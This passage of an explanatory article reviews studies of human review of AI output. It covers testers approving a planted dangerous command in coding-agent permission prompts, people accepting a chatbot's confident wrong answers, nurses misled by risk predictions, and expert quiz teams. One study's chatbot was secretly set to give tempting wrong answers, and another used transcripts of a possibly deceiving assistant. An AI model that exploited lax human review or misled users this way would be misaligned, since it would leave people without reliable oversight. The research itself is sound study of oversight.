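| Anthropic | One dangerous command each | 86.4% | Not measured |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Chatbot answers to reasoning questions | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | An AI's two likeliest answers | 61.0% | 23.0% |
| Gor and colleagues | Answers from two AI teammates | 1.7% | 3.9% |

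In the quiz figures, a team counts as accepting a wrong suggestion only if it gave up its own right answer to do so. The other rows include every acceptance, whatever the person would have answered alone.

### Approving a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behavior was of interest. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

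Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

With this many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about 2 percentage points either way. But each tester met just one dangerous command, so the result could mean either that one tester in seven reads every prompt or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, the other testers will keep approving dangerous commands, while in the second, most people will eventually catch one.

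The study also has no refusal rate for safe commands. The nearest comparison is ordinary use of Claude Code, where people refuse 3% of permission prompts. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts refused a dangerous command only slightly more often. The comparison is rough because the testers and the ordinary users were different people, but it suggests that by then few testers were reading what they approved.

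Ordinary users reject 39% of plans, but this rate is also a poor measure of how often people catch errors, because a person can reject a sound plan after changing their mind or because they want something simpler.

As with its figures on permission prompts, Anthropic had an interest in the result, since a low human catch rate supported its move to automated review. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Some may have seen that the command was dangerous but assumed that nothing there was worth protecting. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The study therefore can't show whether programmers would do better or worse on their own projects.

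### Accepting a wrong answer without being misled

Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton School, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. They used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

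Participants with access to the chatbot, a version of ChatGPT, could consult it on each of seven questions. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It sounded confident in both cases.

People accepted 73.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers across all the experiments, and 79.8% in the first experiment alone, in which 238 people in a laboratory had the chatbot. Reports of the study cite both figures. The overall figure is lowered by an experiment in which some people earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been correct. Those people accepted only about 58% of the wrong answers. Across all the experiments, people overruled 26.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers. This total includes the 19.7% of wrong answers that they replaced with the right answer and the 7.1% that they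 replaced with a different wrong one.

Both figures leave out the questions on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. They also include people who would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot.

The group without a chatbot makes it possible to estimate how often it did. In the first experiment, these people got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong, counting the questions on which they didn't open it. They opened it on 52.8% of these questions. If its presence made no difference to the others, the loss on the questions where they used it was:

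(45.8 − 31.5) ÷ 0.528 = 27 percentage points

People accepted the wrong answer on about 80% of those questions. By this estimate, roughly a third of these acceptances replaced a right answer, and the rest came from people who would have been wrong anyway. The 27-point loss in accuracy is large, but much smaller than the 80% acceptance rate.

Shaw and Nave call every acceptance of a wrong answer "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, but their experiment didn't measure scrutiny. A person could have worked hard on the question, made the usual mistake and found that the chatbot agreed.

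There is better evidence that people failed to notice the chatbot's errors. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence didn't fall detectably when they happened to get more wrong answers from it. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, with the odds about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. However, people rated their trust after the questions, so using the chatbot may have affected the ratings.

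The 61% that Xu and colleagues report comes from a study that gave 46 people questions from a set that included long reading passages, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The analysis covers 122 questions on which the model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence. For each one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

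People adopted one of the model's two suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers judged the model by its most common answer over 20 separate attempts, so one of the two suggestions could be right even on a question the model was counted as getting wrong. On those questions, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time. A wrong suggestion therefore became the final answer in about 48% of responses to those questions (0.61 × 0.78).

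Wrong suggestions didn't make people less accurate overall, either:

| | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-reliance because only the first gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two gains differ. A rough test based on the paper's confidence intervals gives p = 0.09 for the difference. Harmful over-reliance would also have lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, as it did in the chatbot experiment.

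Accepting suggestions was a reasonable policy on these questions. The AI was right on 37.7% of them, and people without help were right on 28.4%. With the suggestions, people were right on 38.3%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI's usual answer.

### Overruling what people already know

People seldom judge hard questions correctly on their own, so these questions are a poor test of whether people give up sound judgments. An experiment with nurses tested this more directly because it included some cases that people could handle easily without the AI but that the AI got wrong.

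Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment that Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The experimental condition determined whether they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

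Good ratings show high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for those who weren't. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

The score can fall by more than 100% because it depends on the gap between participants' concern for emergency patients and their concern for non-emergency patients. Suppose participants without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. If the gap shrinks by 100%, participants are equally concerned about both groups. If it shrinks by 120%, they are 0.6 points more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

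The experiment has no acceptance rate because participants didn't have to accept or reject the prediction outright. They could move their rating partly toward it, as in studies of weight of advice. Still, ratings that lose or reverse the distinction between the two kinds of patient suggest that the prediction outweighed most of what participants could see for themselves.

The notes didn't protect participants, who followed the prediction even when the highlighted data contradicted it. The screen displayed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". People need evidence to check an AI's conclusion, but having it in front of them wasn't enough for these participants.

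The largest losses came from the most misleading predictions, which the researchers included to find out how badly things could go, so these losses don't show the average effect of such a tool. If every case were either one of the best, with a gain of about 60%, or one of the worst, with a loss of about 108%, the AI would need to be right on roughly 64% of cases for the gains and losses to balance. The researchers argue against relying on this kind of average in a hospital, since many small improvements can hide a few disasters.

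Nearly all the participants were students. The patients were past cases, so no one's safety depended on the ratings. The researchers adjusted for clinical experience, and they write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

### Experts who turned down right answers

People can also lose by overruling an AI that is right. In the quiz tournaments, this seems to have been the more common mistake.

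Gor and colleagues recruited 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. In one part of each game, a team discussed a question and gave a first answer, which didn't count toward its score. It then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The 16 AI systems in the tournaments ranged from about 30% to 80% accuracy. Help from the AI raised the teams' accuracy from 42.8% on first answers to 81.7% on final answers.

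The paper reports that teams missed correct AI help 3.9% of the time and that wrong AI answers misled them 1.7% of the time. These percentages have different denominators:

missed help = wrong first answers kept despite a right AI answer ÷ 998 = 3.9%

misled = right first answers given up for a wrong one ÷ 666 = 1.7%

That amounts to about 39 missed answers and 11 harmful switches. The denominators add up to 1,664, but the paper reports only 1,440 decisions and doesn't explain the difference.

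Both denominators also seem to include cases in which the mistake was impossible. A team can't miss correct help if neither AI has the right answer. Other figures in the paper imply that an AI was right and the team wrong on about 550 decisions, far fewer than 998. According to the paper, teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time when one was available, so they missed 5.6%.

Similarly, the AIs can't mislead a team if both agree with the team's right answer. All the harmful switches happened in the 245 cases where the AIs disagreed with each other, so at least one was wrong. Teams made a harmful switch in 4.5% of those cases. When only cases that allowed each mistake are counted, the two kinds of mistake are about equally likely. Teams missed help more often in total mainly because they had more chances to.

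The low rate of being misled also leaves out many wrong suggestions that teams accepted. About half the time, a team had no first answer or wasn't confident in one. In these cases, it adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right 73.4% of the time. So experts, too, accepted most AI answers when they didn't know the answer themselves, including many wrong ones. Accepting these wrong answers rarely counts as being misled, because the teams had no right answer to lose, whereas the testers' approvals of dangerous commands counted as errors whether or not they had first had the right answer.

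### Agreement with one's own mistake

About half of the missed answers came from 31 unusual cases in which a team's first answer was wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other AI gave the right one. Teams failed to switch in 20 of these cases (64.5%). In the other 967 cases with a wrong first answer, they missed correct help only 2.0% of the time.

The effect was stronger when teams were confident in their wrong answer. Confident teams kept it in 17 of 21 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for unsure teams. Support from an AI also helped teams keep right answers. They gave up 0.5% of their right answers when at least one AI agreed, compared with 12.9% when neither did.

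Gor and colleagues attribute the failure to switch to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already believes. But the teams had a good reason to keep an answer when one of the two AIs agreed with it. The paper's counts imply that when the AIs disagreed, one of them supported the team's right answer in at least 183 cases and its wrong answer in 31. A team that always kept an answer supported by one AI would have been right in about 86% of these cases. The rule did badly in the 31 cases because the researchers selected them afterward as cases where it fails.

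This kind of agreement is less useful when people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. In the chatbot experiments, the wrong answer was always the one people were most likely to reach on their own, so agreement was weak evidence that an answer was right. A second opinion that repeats a common error makes the error seem more credible, and may also remove the disagreement that would have made the person think again.

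### Rare errors, habit and low stakes

People who expect few errors have little reason to look for them. If one permission prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, and reading a prompt properly takes 10 seconds longer than clicking "approve", a programmer who reads every prompt would spend, on average, over five and a half extra hours for each dangerous command. That may be worthwhile if the command would destroy a company's database, but not if it would delete a temporary file.

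Half the answers in the chatbot experiments were wrong, so the rarity of errors can't explain those results. How rare people believe errors to be may matter more. Most participants never found out whether an answer was right, and an AI that sounds confident gives few signs of its mistakes. Participants in the puzzle study described earlier also greatly overestimated how often the AI was right.

Habit could explain why refusals fell from 17% to 5% as testers answered more prompts, but so could fatigue. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous command appeared may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The fall accounts for only a small part of the problem, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. If habit explains those approvals too, the testers must have formed it in earlier work.

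The third chatbot experiment gives some idea of how much low stakes matter. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct.

| | Wrong chatbot answers overruled | Right chatbot answers overruled | Correct without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 42.4% |
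| Pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 64.2% |

With pay and feedback, people overruled more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they weren't simply becoming more suspicious. The group without pay and feedback overruled right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, and the paper reports that the difference wasn't significant.

Because the same people got both pay and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback could have taught people that the chatbot was unreliable. Pay could have made them think harder, and the last column suggests that it did. It shows results for one question that people answered without the chatbot, so learning about its reliability couldn't have helped. People who got pay and feedback answered this question correctly far more often. Being better at solving the questions themselves would also have made it easier for them to recognize the chatbot's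 mistakes on the others.

Even so, people who received pay and feedback accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Larger rewards might have lowered that rate further, but low stakes are unlikely to fully explain it. The effects of stakes and skill are also hard to separate in the quiz tournaments, because the players were experts who wanted to win.

### Less effort, or different thinking?

Checking a suggestion can take more work than answering the question. Xu and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier. A reader who has missed a detail in a long story can find it quickly once they know from a suggestion what to look for. On tedious problems, such as a long chain of logical conditions, checking the suggestion means solving the problem, and people seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut. In some groups of questions where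 people failed to adopt a correct suggestion, that suggestion was often the second of the two on the screen, so people may have given too much weight to the first.

People may put in less effort when they have a better AI to rely on. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) by having 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI judged the applicants less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. They also spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to select the candidate the AI recommended.

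Reduced effort alone can't fully explain this result. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation would be exactly as accurate as their AI, so those with the better AI would still do better. For the order to reverse, recruiters with the weaker AI must have corrected enough of its mistakes to overtake the others, or recruiters with the better AI must have changed some of its correct recommendations to wrong ones. Dell'Acqua did find that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better over time.

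The nursing researchers think the AI's prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and they reject the explanation that participants put in less effort by consciously leaving the decision to the AI. A participant who saw a low risk estimate might consider a rising heart rate minor, when it might otherwise have alarmed them. This would explain why the notes on the patient's data made so little difference. But the final ratings alone don't show whether a participant reinterpreted the evidence or just glanced at the red bar and stopped.

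If people accept wrong suggestions because they aren't trying, then rewards, accountability or fewer prompts might help. If the AI's answer changes how they read the evidence, they would do better to form a judgment before they see the AI's answer. The quiz teams had to do this on every question, and they seldom gave up a right answer. But they were also experts who could discuss each question and watch how the AI systems performed over several rounds, so the tournament can't show how much answering first helped.

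### More time to think

In the second chatbot experiment, a time limit doesn't seem to have made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The 228 participants (of 485) who had 30 seconds per question accepted 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit. But in the paper's combined analysis, acceptance under time pressure was 80%, and the paper doesn't explain why the figures differ.

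Time pressure had a clearer effect on what people did after rejecting a wrong answer. In the combined analysis, people under time pressure overruled the chatbot and got the question right in only 6.2% of cases. In another 13.8%, they didn't accept its answer but were still wrong, which may include people who ran out of time.

Making people wait could therefore help, as long as they use the time to think. Shaw and Nave cite a 2024 experiment by Bilancini and colleagues in which a delay made people deliberate more on questions of the same kind, though it did not test how people respond to AI advice. Gor and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI's wrong suggestions because the interface made them engage with the problem before settling on an answer.

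However, programmers who don't know a command is dangerous will approve it as readily after a ten-second delay as after one second. The delay would also apply to every safe command, and people who wait through hundreds of those may stop using the time to read.
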